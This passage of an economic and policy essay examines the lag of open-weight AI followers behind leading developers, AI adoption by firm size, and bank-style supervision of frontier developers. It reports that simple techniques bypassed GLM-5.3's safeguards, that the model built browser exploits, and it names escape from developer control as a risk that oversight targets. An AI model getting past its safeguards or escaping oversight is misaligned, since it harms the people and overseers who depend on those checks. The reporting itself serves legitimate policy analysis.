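Goldstein and Salib also expect followers to catch up quickly because capability rises slowly with computing. A scaling law describes how a model's error in predicting text falls as developers use more computing to train it. Suppose, with an invented exponent, that the error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing has an error 10^0.05 times as large, or only about 12% higher. The leader would need about a million times as much computing to halve its error.

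Customers don't pay for predicting text, so a broader measure is more useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Epoch AI's data imply that the score rises by about 15 points each time computing grows tenfold. The best scores have recently risen by about two points a month, so a follower with a tenth of the computing and equally good methods would be seven or eight months behind.

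Some followers have done better than this. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 and used about an eleventh as much computing. Even if better methods cut the computing needed tenfold each year, they would have cut it only about threefold in that time. Moonshot may have gained from distillation, or the comparison may be wrong, since Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's computing speculative.

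Small developers may benefit much less from new methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. In small experiments, all the improvements it tested together cut the computing needed about eightfold. Extrapolated to a large modern training run, the same trend gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold. That is a very long extrapolation, since the largest experiment used about a hundred-thousandth of that run's computing. If it is roughly right, a university laboratory would miss most of the saving, but Moonshot would not, because it trained Kimi K2.5 with more than 50 times the computing of that large run.

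### Long tasks

A small difference in error can matter a great deal when an AI model has to complete many steps without a mistake. Suppose the leader's model makes a fatal mistake in one step out of 1,000 and the follower's in one out of 575. On a task with 100 steps, they succeed 90% and 84% of the time. With 1,000 steps, the rates are 37% and 18%, and with 3,000 steps they are 5% and 0.5%. A customer with short tasks might not notice the difference, while one with long tasks might find only the leader's model worth paying for. (Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so their success rates needn't fall this quickly.)

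The ratio between these error rates comes from Mozilla, which used METR's data to estimate that the best closed models can handle software tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models. But open-weight models can handle tasks of the same length about 4.4 months later, so if only the leader can do a task this spring, a follower can probably do it by autumn.

Tests of hacking ability suggest that followers are further behind on long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On simulated attacks with many stages, it only matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network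 that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the result on simulated attacks weaker because it has few such simulations, and a model can stall either by failing to solve a particular step or by losing track of the plan.

Customers may also pay mainly for the best model even when cheaper ones are nearly as good. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up. Once an open-weight model can do a task, the price of that task falls sharply. On this view, a leader can charge high prices for years, though for a different set of tasks every few months.

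### Measuring the gap

Raschka calculated Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag by counting the days to 3 December from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The other 29 days, almost a third of the lag, accumulated after that because no better open-weight model had appeared.

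The gap at release shows no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in January 2025, and Amazon's Ergo 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. The average gap has also changed little. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended one trend line to predict that the gap would close on that date, which was also the day of Raschka's measurement. Dborin also averaged 18 benchmarks and found a steady gap of just under five months, which proved much more accurate.

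In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months in October. On the version of Epoch AI's index calculated from cybersecurity tests alone, GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, so it was four or five months behind at release. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when Moonshot released its model's weights in November, the model had reached the level of a closed model from June, again a gap of about five months.

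All these figures could be too low if followers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are secret. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the secret ones. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as data analysis. For many customers, a follower is therefore probably further behind than its public benchmark scores suggest.

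### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3 is the most famous case of a cheap follower. DeepSeek released it in December 2024 and put its training cost at just over $5 million. In SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, it scores 94.1 on a composite of four tests, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI had put the cost of its older and weaker GPT-4 at more than $100 million.

Dylan Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis objected that the $5 million figure left out the research DeepSeek needed to learn how to train a model so cheaply. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that OpenAI's published training costs leave out research too. They add that anyone can now train a model as good as V3 for about $5 million, because DeepSeek has already done the research.

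The reply about OpenAI is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a company can become a serious follower for $5 million. DeepSeek's research computing would have cost between $20 million and $50 million, before staff pay, if final training runs made up the same share of it as at the three developers Denain and Wu studied. A company that spent $5 million on a copy of V3 today would also struggle to sell it, since anyone can download better models for free.

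V3 was cheap, but not wildly out of line with the trend. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, not one year as Goldstein and Salib write, and at the eight-month rate the cost would fall sixfold in that time. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, which makes V3 about eight times cheaper. With OpenAI's figure of $100 million, V3 was 20 times cheaper, a fall of about 5.5-fold a year. V3 was also a better model, so the cost of matching GPT-4 fell somewhat more than either comparison shows.

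### Why the gap could widen

Every measured gap is between models that the public can use. If a leader's engineers work with a model for two months before its release, a follower that is three months behind by Raschka's measure is actually five months behind. Keeping a model private may lengthen the leader's advantage as well as hide it, because followers can't distil a model they can't query.

AI is also doing more of the research at the leading companies. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from 2% to about 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The feedback loop of AI improving AI could sustain itself if doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that efficiency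 has grown by 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms and research effort by 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, so an error of a tenth in either number could put it below 1.

Some obstacles would slow the leaders down. If the best new methods only help in very large training runs, AI researchers would have to wait for more chips. They may also find it hard to divide their work and combine the results. These obstacles don't necessarily help followers, though, since the leaders have the most chips.

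Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, and United States export controls make it harder for them to catch up by limiting the chips they can buy. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If a Chinese developer had a seventh of an American rival's computing and equally good methods, the ECI figures above imply that it would be about 13 points, or more than six months, behind. The average gap for open-weight models in early 2026 was 8 points, so the followers seem to have made up part of the difference in other ways.

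User feedback could give closed developers another advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that these developers may apply reinforcement learning directly to what their users do. User data would then matter more than Goldstein and Salib think. A company that publishes its weights may never see how most people use its model.

Followers may also stop publishing their models' weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Rising training costs give developers more reason to charge for their models. Amazon, however, has released Ergo's weights, and according to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open weights but decided against it. If every follower kept its weights private, customers could still buy from several companies, but nobody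 could run a near-frontier model without a developer's permission.

### What a few months are worth

In ordinary commerce, a lead of a few months matters a lot to developers and much less to their customers. Anthropic, for instance, earns most of its revenue from new models, before followers catch up. But a company that uses AI to answer routine emails loses little by waiting. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

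A small bank could buy last year's accounts software and lose little, because deposits and loan payments worked the same way from one year to the next, and few people chose a bank for that software. An AI developer that is a year behind has a much bigger problem, because its product competes with models that are free to download.

In cybersecurity, a few months can decide whether defenders or attackers find a flaw first. The organisations that received Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer,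 Z.ai, but independent tests also show that the model is dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. It built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

A short period of concentrated capability can be useful if the leader shares its model with defenders, but dangerous if the leader uses the model for attacks or loses control of it. The head start helps only if companies fix the flaws and users install the updates before a follower publishes a comparable model.

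Research automation is different because it could widen a lead in capability even if followers never fell further behind in time. Suppose a follower stays four months behind a leader whose ECI score rises by 2 points a month, so the follower is always 8 points behind. If research automation then triples the pace of progress for both, the follower is still four months behind, but the gap in scores grows to 24 points, which is the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, released 15 months apart.

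## Whether large users of AI pull ahead of small ones

Even a firm that rents its AI model has to prepare before the model is useful, and a large firm can spread the cost of that preparation over more work.

### The fixed costs of using a rented model

An insurer that wants a model to handle claims has to correct its old records and connect the model to them. Its managers have to decide which claims a person will still check, its security staff have to make sure the model can't leak customers' data, and its lawyers have to review the developer's contract and the rules on automated decisions. Staff training is only partly a fixed cost, because a course takes the same effort to write for ten employees as for ten thousand, but every employee who attends loses working time.

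Suppose all this costs $300,000, and the model then saves $6.50 of staff time on each claim and uses 50 cents' worth of tokens. (These figures are invented.) The insurer recovers its money after 50,000 claims, which takes under three weeks for an insurer with 1 million claims a year and five years for one with 10,000. Even free tokens would only cut the small insurer's wait to 4.6 years. Cheaper preparation would help much more. If an AI agent could do most of the work of connecting the records, and the cost fell to $30,000, the small insurer would recover it in six months.

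Large firms usually have more to prepare, though, because they have more old systems and departments. McElheran (2025) notes that they benefit from economies of scale and better-developed organisation, but face higher adjustment costs than newer firms. In American manufacturing, McElheran (2026) finds that AI's average effect on business performance is quite negative at first and that growth follows. A large firm is more likely to have the money to get through the initial decline.

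Smaller European firms give cost as a reason for not using AI more. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports on an October survey in which 42% of small and mid-sized companies were using AI or related management software. Most described their use as limited and experimental, and high costs and a lack of skills were barriers to wider use.

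### Earlier IT outside banking

The end of branching limits makes it hard to isolate IT's effect on banking. Most other industries never had such limits, and studies of those industries find that IT played a larger role in concentration.

*Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen 2020) finds that proprietary IT, meaning systems that firms build for their own use, explains most of the growth in concentration across American industries, and that the top four firms in each industry benefit disproportionately. According to Becker's Hospital Review, companies outside the software industry raised their yearly spending on such software from $19 billion in 1985 to more than $240 billion, and large firms account for most of the increase. In an essay quoted by EnterpriseAM, Bessen puts the chance that a top-four firm loses its place within four years at around 10%, down from over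 20%.

Large firms can afford more software, so their size could explain their IT use rather than the other way round. To address this, Bessen uses the share of sedentary jobs in each industry as an instrumental variable. People who sit at desks are more likely to work with computers, so industries with many of them tended to adopt IT earlier and more heavily. But these industries may also have concentrated for other reasons, for instance because office services are easier to sell nationwide than haircuts or building work. If so, the estimate overstates IT's effect on concentration.

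In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) follow about 5,000 individual American firms in Census Bureau data. They suggest that IT lets a firm copy the routines of its best branch to all the others. The pharmacy chain CVS, for example, rolled out one digital system across 4,000 pharmacies.

In a summary of the research, covering 2004 to 2013, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang report that each extra $60 of IT spending per worker was associated with two more employees and $1 million more revenue at the average firm. A firm with 1,000 workers would be spending $60,000 more on IT for $1 million more in sales. A return that high suggests that part of the association comes from growing firms buying more IT. The economists also compare changes over periods of up to five years and use an instrumental variable, and both methods suggest that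 IT causes growth. However, their instrument is Bessen's measure, the share of jobs that are sedentary, so the two studies could share the same error.

The gain in revenue rises steadily with firm size and is clearly different from zero only among larger firms. Small firms that spent more on IT took on more staff without a clear rise in sales. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2025) also report in slides that concentration rose faster in industries where IT investment grew faster between 2004 and 2013.

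IT can also reduce the need for firms to be large, by making it easier to buy from outside suppliers. In an earlier paper, *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues asked whether IT was partly responsible for a decline in the average size of American firms.

### When IT gets cheaper

*Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard, 2019), the study that bears most directly on falling prices, measures the hardware and software of French firms between 1995 and 2007. Within an industry, larger firms use more IT per worker and more IT relative to their other equipment. This holds from firms with a few workers to multinationals with tens of thousands.

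Lashkari and colleagues explain this by the need for coordination rather than by large firms spreading a fixed cost. They argue that a firm becomes harder to coordinate as it grows, and that IT helps with coordination, so a large firm has more use for it. Suppose IT makes up 10% of a large firm's costs and 4% of a small one's. If the price of IT halves and both keep buying the same amount, the large firm's costs fall by 5% and the small firm's by 2%. The large firm can then cut its prices and take customers from the small one. Firms do seem to keep buying similar amounts. The paper estimates that when IT becomes 10% cheaper relative to other inputs, firms use only about 4% more of it relative to those inputs.

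Lashkari and colleagues put these estimates into a model of the French economy and lower the price of IT by as much as it fell between 1990 and 2007. In the model, the market share of the top 1% and 5% of firms rises by about half as much as it did in reality. In the published version (2024), they write that cheaper IT can explain "much" of the change. This result depends on the model being right, but it doesn't rely on Bessen's instrument, so it is useful independent support.

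So cheaper IT probably favoured large firms in many industries. The French mechanism may also help explain why banking looks different. Until about 2010, IT made up similar shares of large and small American banks' expenses, so falling IT prices would have cut their costs by similar percentages.

Whether AI will have the same effect depends partly on who can use it. A rival can't rent the software that a retailer wrote to run its own warehouses, and Bessen (2018) sees the success of such systems as evidence that technical knowledge is spreading more slowly between firms. But the rival can rent the same AI model, so Bessen's mechanism would work mainly through what large firms build around the model, such as private data and connections to their own systems. The French mechanism would work even without proprietary technology or data if large firms spent a larger share of their costs on AI.

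### AI use by firm size

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the six surveys up to early October. AI use was 40.7% at firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% at those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% at those with 50 to 99. In every smaller group it was between 21% and 24%.

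AI use was at 23.3% among firms with one to four employees, slightly higher than among those with five to 19, but this is recent. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between December and May AI use had grown only among firms with at least 20 employees, and that the smallest firms were still below 20%.

Payment records show a similar order by firm size. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, tracks which businesses pay for AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half paid for it in September, that small businesses lagged behind medium-sized and large ones, and that industry mattered much more than size. The records leave out free tools and AI built into other software, which small firms may rely on more.

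The gap looks wider in Europe than in the United States. Across the EU, 41% of large firms, 21% of medium-sized ones and 11% of small ones used AI in 2024, according to Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026). Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (2026) finds that smaller firms are behind in every country studied. European surveys usually leave out firms with fewer than ten employees and ask about specific technologies, so their figures aren't comparable with American ones.

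Latvia's statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, asks the same firms about AI and older software. The table uses its 2026 results, from *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

| Technology | Large firms | Medium firms | Small firms | Large firms' rate divided by small firms' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business intelligence software | 78.2% | 33.4% | 10.6% | 7.4 |
| AI | 62.9% | 28.8% | 15.3% | 4.1 |
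| Customer management software | 61.6% | 36.0% | 15.8% | 3.9 |
| Software for planning the whole business | 96.1% | 63.9% | 33.0% | 2.9 |
| Paid cloud services | 87.3% | 66.6% | 46.0% | 1.9 |

AI's gap between large and small firms is in the middle of the range, so it isn't unusual for business software. Cloud services have the narrowest gap, perhaps because a firm can rent storage or email with little preparation. The ratio also has to shrink as a technology spreads, because the share of large firms using it can't exceed 100%. In Finland, where use is much more common, 55% of all firms and 83% of those with at least 100 employees used AI in 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

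### Adoption and intensity

A large firm is more likely to answer yes to these surveys even if its employees use AI no more than those at small firms. If each employee has a 2% chance of using AI, independently of the others, a firm with five employees has a 10% chance of having at least one user, and a firm with 250 has a more than 99% chance.

Estimates of AI adoption also vary widely between surveys. At the end of 2025, the Census survey put AI use at 18% of firms, while a survey of executives implied that 78% of employees worked at a firm that used it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes the difference mainly to what each survey samples and counts. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census answers by employment and gets 32%, so weighting accounts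 for less than a quarter of the gap. The wording of the questions and who answers them probably matter more.

The same paper finds that 57% of the firms using AI last winter used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Most of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Much stronger models have come out since, so these findings may already be out of date.

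Spending on AI per worker, or as a share of costs, would be a better measure than adoption. If this spending rises with firm size, as IT spending did in France, falling AI prices will help large firms more. None of these surveys reports it by firm size.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that use AI in more parts of their business report better commercial performance, and Colajanni finds that AI adoption in Europe goes with higher labour productivity. But successful firms may use more AI because they have more money to experiment with. Neither study tests whether AI users take market share from competitors, and a firm can become more productive without gaining share if its rivals improve just as quickly.

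### AI at large and small banks

Banks are a good test case because economists already know a lot about how they used earlier information technology. Large banks can build their own AI systems, while most small ones will probably get AI through their core providers.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation by Financial Innovators* (Timmerman 2025), a Federal Reserve study, counts AI patents filed between 2000 and 2020 by banks, other financial firms and nonfinancial companies. All of these firms also held at least one patent related to finance. At the start of the period, nonfinancial companies filed about 3.7 times as many AI patents per firm as banks did. Filings per firm then grew by about 16% a year at banks, 11% at other financial firms and 3% at nonfinancial companies. Large diversified banks drove the growth among banks, and smaller regional banks contributed much less.

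A few banks also held most of the banks' AI patents. Timmerman's estimates imply an HHI of about 3,900 for banks at the start of the period, compared with about 450 for nonfinancial companies. Part of this difference arises because the data included far fewer banks, and an HHI tends to be higher when there are fewer firms. The HHI for banks then stayed roughly level for two decades. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly firms share the patents, rose for all three groups. Timmerman concludes that the gap in AI between large and small banks may be widening.

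That suspicion is reasonable, but patents are weak evidence for it because they record what a bank invented rather than what it uses. A community bank that rents an excellent fraud detector holds no patent on it, and a bank without any finance patents isn't in the data. The data also end before the release of ChatGPT, and since then banks have been able to rent abilities they would once have had to develop.

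Some of the patents fit the French explanation. Banks concentrated more than the other two groups on AI for planning and control, which includes methods for managing workflow and forecasting. A bank with branches in 35 states has more to coordinate than one with three branches in one county, so it may gain more from such tools.

According to the Census Bureau, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI in May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* had already found rates of 50% to 60% among very large finance firms the previous winter. Larger firms therefore seem more likely to use AI within finance too, but the finance figures combine banks with insurers and other firms, so they don't give a rate for community banks.

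For small banks, delay may be a bigger problem than price. They have to wait for their core provider to connect new tools, while a large bank with its own engineers can replace a model much sooner. The delay could matter a lot in fraud detection, because criminals can download a model that is only months behind the best.

### The case for levelling

AI could also help small firms catch up, because it supplies skills that they can't afford to employ. A company with five employees doesn't have enough work to employ a programmer, a lawyer and a translator, while a large company does, and pays them less per hour than outside specialists charge.

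Suppose a large firm employs a programmer at $60 an hour, while a small firm that needs only 100 hours of programming a year pays a freelancer $100 an hour. If an AI model can do the same work for $30 an hour, the large firm saves $30 an hour, the small firm saves $70, and the small firm's disadvantage disappears. The large firm got its lower rate by hiring a full-time employee, which is a kind of fixed cost, but the small firm can now buy the same skill by the token.

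This works only if the small firm can tell good work from bad. The large firm's programmer can check the model's code, and its lawyers can check a contract. The small firm may have to trust the model or pay a specialist to check the work, which uses up some of the saving. Large customers can also negotiate discounts.

The Census figures give the argument a little support, since the smallest firms use AI slightly more than some larger ones. Allen calls their adoption stronger than their size alone would suggest, and cites a study that found a jump in AI-related business formation in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. But Allen thinks adoption rates can't show whether AI is an equaliser or the largest firms are getting most of the gains. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) goes further and credits AI with job growth at small businesses. The Chamber is a business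 lobby, though, and small firms can add jobs even while large ones grow faster.

If AI helps small firms compete with large ones, small firms' share of sales should rise most in industries where AI can do much of the work. If it favours large firms, the top four firms' share should rise most in those industries. This comparison would have the same weakness as Bessen's, because industries that suit AI differ from others in many ways.

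Community banks could provide a better test. They rarely change core providers, so most have little control over when they get a new AI tool. If one provider releases a tool a year before another, economists could compare similar banks that use the two providers. Lower costs or faster deposit growth at the banks that got the tool first would show that rented AI helps small banks. To tell whether small banks were catching up with large ones, economists would also have to measure what large banks gained from AI over the same year.

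## What bank supervision suggests for overseeing a few AI developers

If only a few companies can afford to build frontier AI, a government has only a few companies to watch. Inspectors can get to know each company's systems, and a rule that binds three or four developers may cover most of the risk. But the failure of any one developer then hurts more customers, each developer has more experts than the regulator, and officials will hesitate to punish a company that much of the economy depends on.

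Whether fewer developers are safer depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance a year of a serious failure. If the failure is an outage, ten equal developers do the same average damage as a monopolist, because there are ten times as many failures but each hits a tenth as many customers. The monopolist's customers, though, have no other developer to switch to. If the failure is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm depends little on market share. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is 9.6% with ten developers and 1% with one, so fewer developers are safer, provided they don't become more careless.

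A supervisor that oversees few firms also has fewer others to compare each one with. A bank examiner can check one bank's loan losses against those of hundreds of similar banks.

### How supervisors restrain large banks

Government examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, described their powers to CNBC, as relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管* (2026). Examiners can see internal systems and question staff. Supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out its managers or, in extreme cases, close the bank. In 2018, for example, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing after staff had opened accounts without customers' permission, and it kept the limit until 2025.

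*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) offers some evidence that close supervision works. The Federal Reserve has 12 districts and gives more attention to the largest banks in each, so a bank that ranks among the largest in its district can get more attention than a bank of similar size in another district. The paper compares such banks. The closely supervised ones had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

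Stress tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. In 2009 American regulators tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion between them in capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. The world's roughly 30 most important banks must also hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their assets, weighted by risk. This percentage rises with a bank's size and its connections to other banks. Large banks also write resolution plans, which explain how the authorities could close or sell them without a public rescue.

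These rules are partly meant to reduce the cheap borrowing that too-big-to-fail banks enjoy. *The Consolidation of the Financial Services Industry* (Berger, Demsetz and Strahan, 1999) identified this advantage as a possible reason for banks to merge. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, regulators and finance ministries, concluded in 2021 that the reforms had made large banks safer and easier to close, without a material loss of lending. It found that the funding advantage had shrunk but not disappeared. Because several reforms took effect at about the same time, the Board could not cleanly separate their effects.

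### The failures of 2023

Two years later, trouble at several banks tested the rules more severely. Silicon Valley Bank's assets had grown from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had seen many of its problems before it failed. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, but supervisors had not forced it to fix them quickly enough. The rules had also lagged behind the bank's growth. Congress had loosened the requirements for banks of its size in 2018, and it would not have taken its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. An earlier test might still have missed the danger, because the severe scenario for 2022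 assumed that interest rates would fall, and the bank lost money because they rose.

The government then protected all the bank's depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. It evidently decided that the bank was too important to let its depositors lose money, even though the strictest rules had not applied to it.

The rescues of Credit Suisse and First Republic each made a very large bank even larger. Credit Suisse was on the list of the world's most important banks and had a resolution plan. When depositors fled, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees instead, although the Financial Stability Board later judged that the plan could have been used. JPMorgan Chase already held more than 10% of American deposits, but it was able to buy First Republic in May 2023 because the limit on mergers exempts failing banks.

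Supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses but acted too slowly, which is the most worrying part of this record for AI. Overseers would need the authority and the willingness to make an AI developer change course, as well as access to its systems.

### Compliance as a fixed cost

Whether it has one branch or a thousand, a bank has to read a new rule, write a policy and train someone to enforce it. *Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, 2016), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, estimated from a survey of community banks that compliance accounted for 8.7% of noninterest expense at banks with less than $100 million of assets and 2.9% at those with $1 billion to $10 billion.

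Suppose a typical bank has $60 million of assets in the smaller group and $2.4 billion in the larger group, 40 times as much. If compliance were a pure fixed cost and other expenses grew with assets, its share of expenses would fall from 8.7% in the smaller group to about 0.2% in the larger. The larger group's share was 2.9%, which implies a drop of about a fifth for each doubling in size. Kovner and colleagues found that IT spending per dollar of revenue fell by less than 5% for each doubling. Compliance therefore seems much closer to a fixed cost than bank computing is, although bankers estimated their own compliance costs and may have included work they would have done anyway.

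Supervision can therefore increase the concentration that makes it necessary. Hill makes the same point about continuous supervision, which is expensive and may protect large firms from small competitors.

### Thresholds in AI law

Legislators have tried to avoid this by exempting small developers. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test the model for serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a full safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after agreeing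 amendments, also uses a $500 million test. It puts the oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator.

Most small developers fall well below these thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that the run cost $40 million. At the same price per operation, a training run at the EU threshold would cost about $20 million, and one at the Californian threshold about $200 million. Both figures have since fallen as chips have improved, but a start-up that adapts someone else's model for dentists still spends far less than either.

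The thresholds also miss some capable models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token of text. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 6 × 10^24 operations before reinforcement learning. That is below the EU threshold, yet the model scored nearly as high as GPT-5. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but only after someone notices it. Better training methods will let more capable models fall below any fixed threshold each year.

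Revenue thresholds have a different weakness, in that they could lag behind a firm that grows quickly, as bank rules did at Silicon Valley Bank. AI developers grow much faster than banks. xAI had a model in the top three 17 months after its founding, when it may well have earned less than $500 million in a year.

The penalties are small for the largest developers. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law firm Ashurst, in its note *AI services*, doubts that regulatory fines below the maximum would deter big technology companies at all.

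### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for much stronger rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, expands this proposal into five principles for legislation. According to Parekh, they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. One principle would require developers to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it. The other four resemble tools bank supervisors already have.

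| Tool in banking | Nearest part of Amodei's plan | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Resident examiners | Outside evaluators inside the company | As proposed in September, they could only investigate and report |
| Stress tests | Tests by government or licensed firms, with power to block training or release | Experts have not agreed on what counts as passing |
| Capital surcharges that rise with size | Safety requirements that rise with capability | Capital is in dollars, but safety has no common unit |
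| Limits on a bank's growth | A wait before a much stronger model can help improve the next one | The wait applies without any misconduct |
| Resolution plans | None | |

Anthropic has begun to apply parts of this to itself. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. He says Anthropic may lengthen its wait. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, which is a good reason for a law that binds all of them.

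Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team of evaluators from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the agreements fall short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

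Hill doubts that evaluators without enforcement powers are comparable to bank supervisors. She thinks they look much like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating a concern, which would partly meet this objection. Publication gives evaluators some leverage, since a developer that ignores a public warning risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, but that leverage is much weaker than the power to order a developer to stop.

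An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, gave the government only a narrow power to stop a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a release or use only if they foresaw an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that a rival proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is much stronger.

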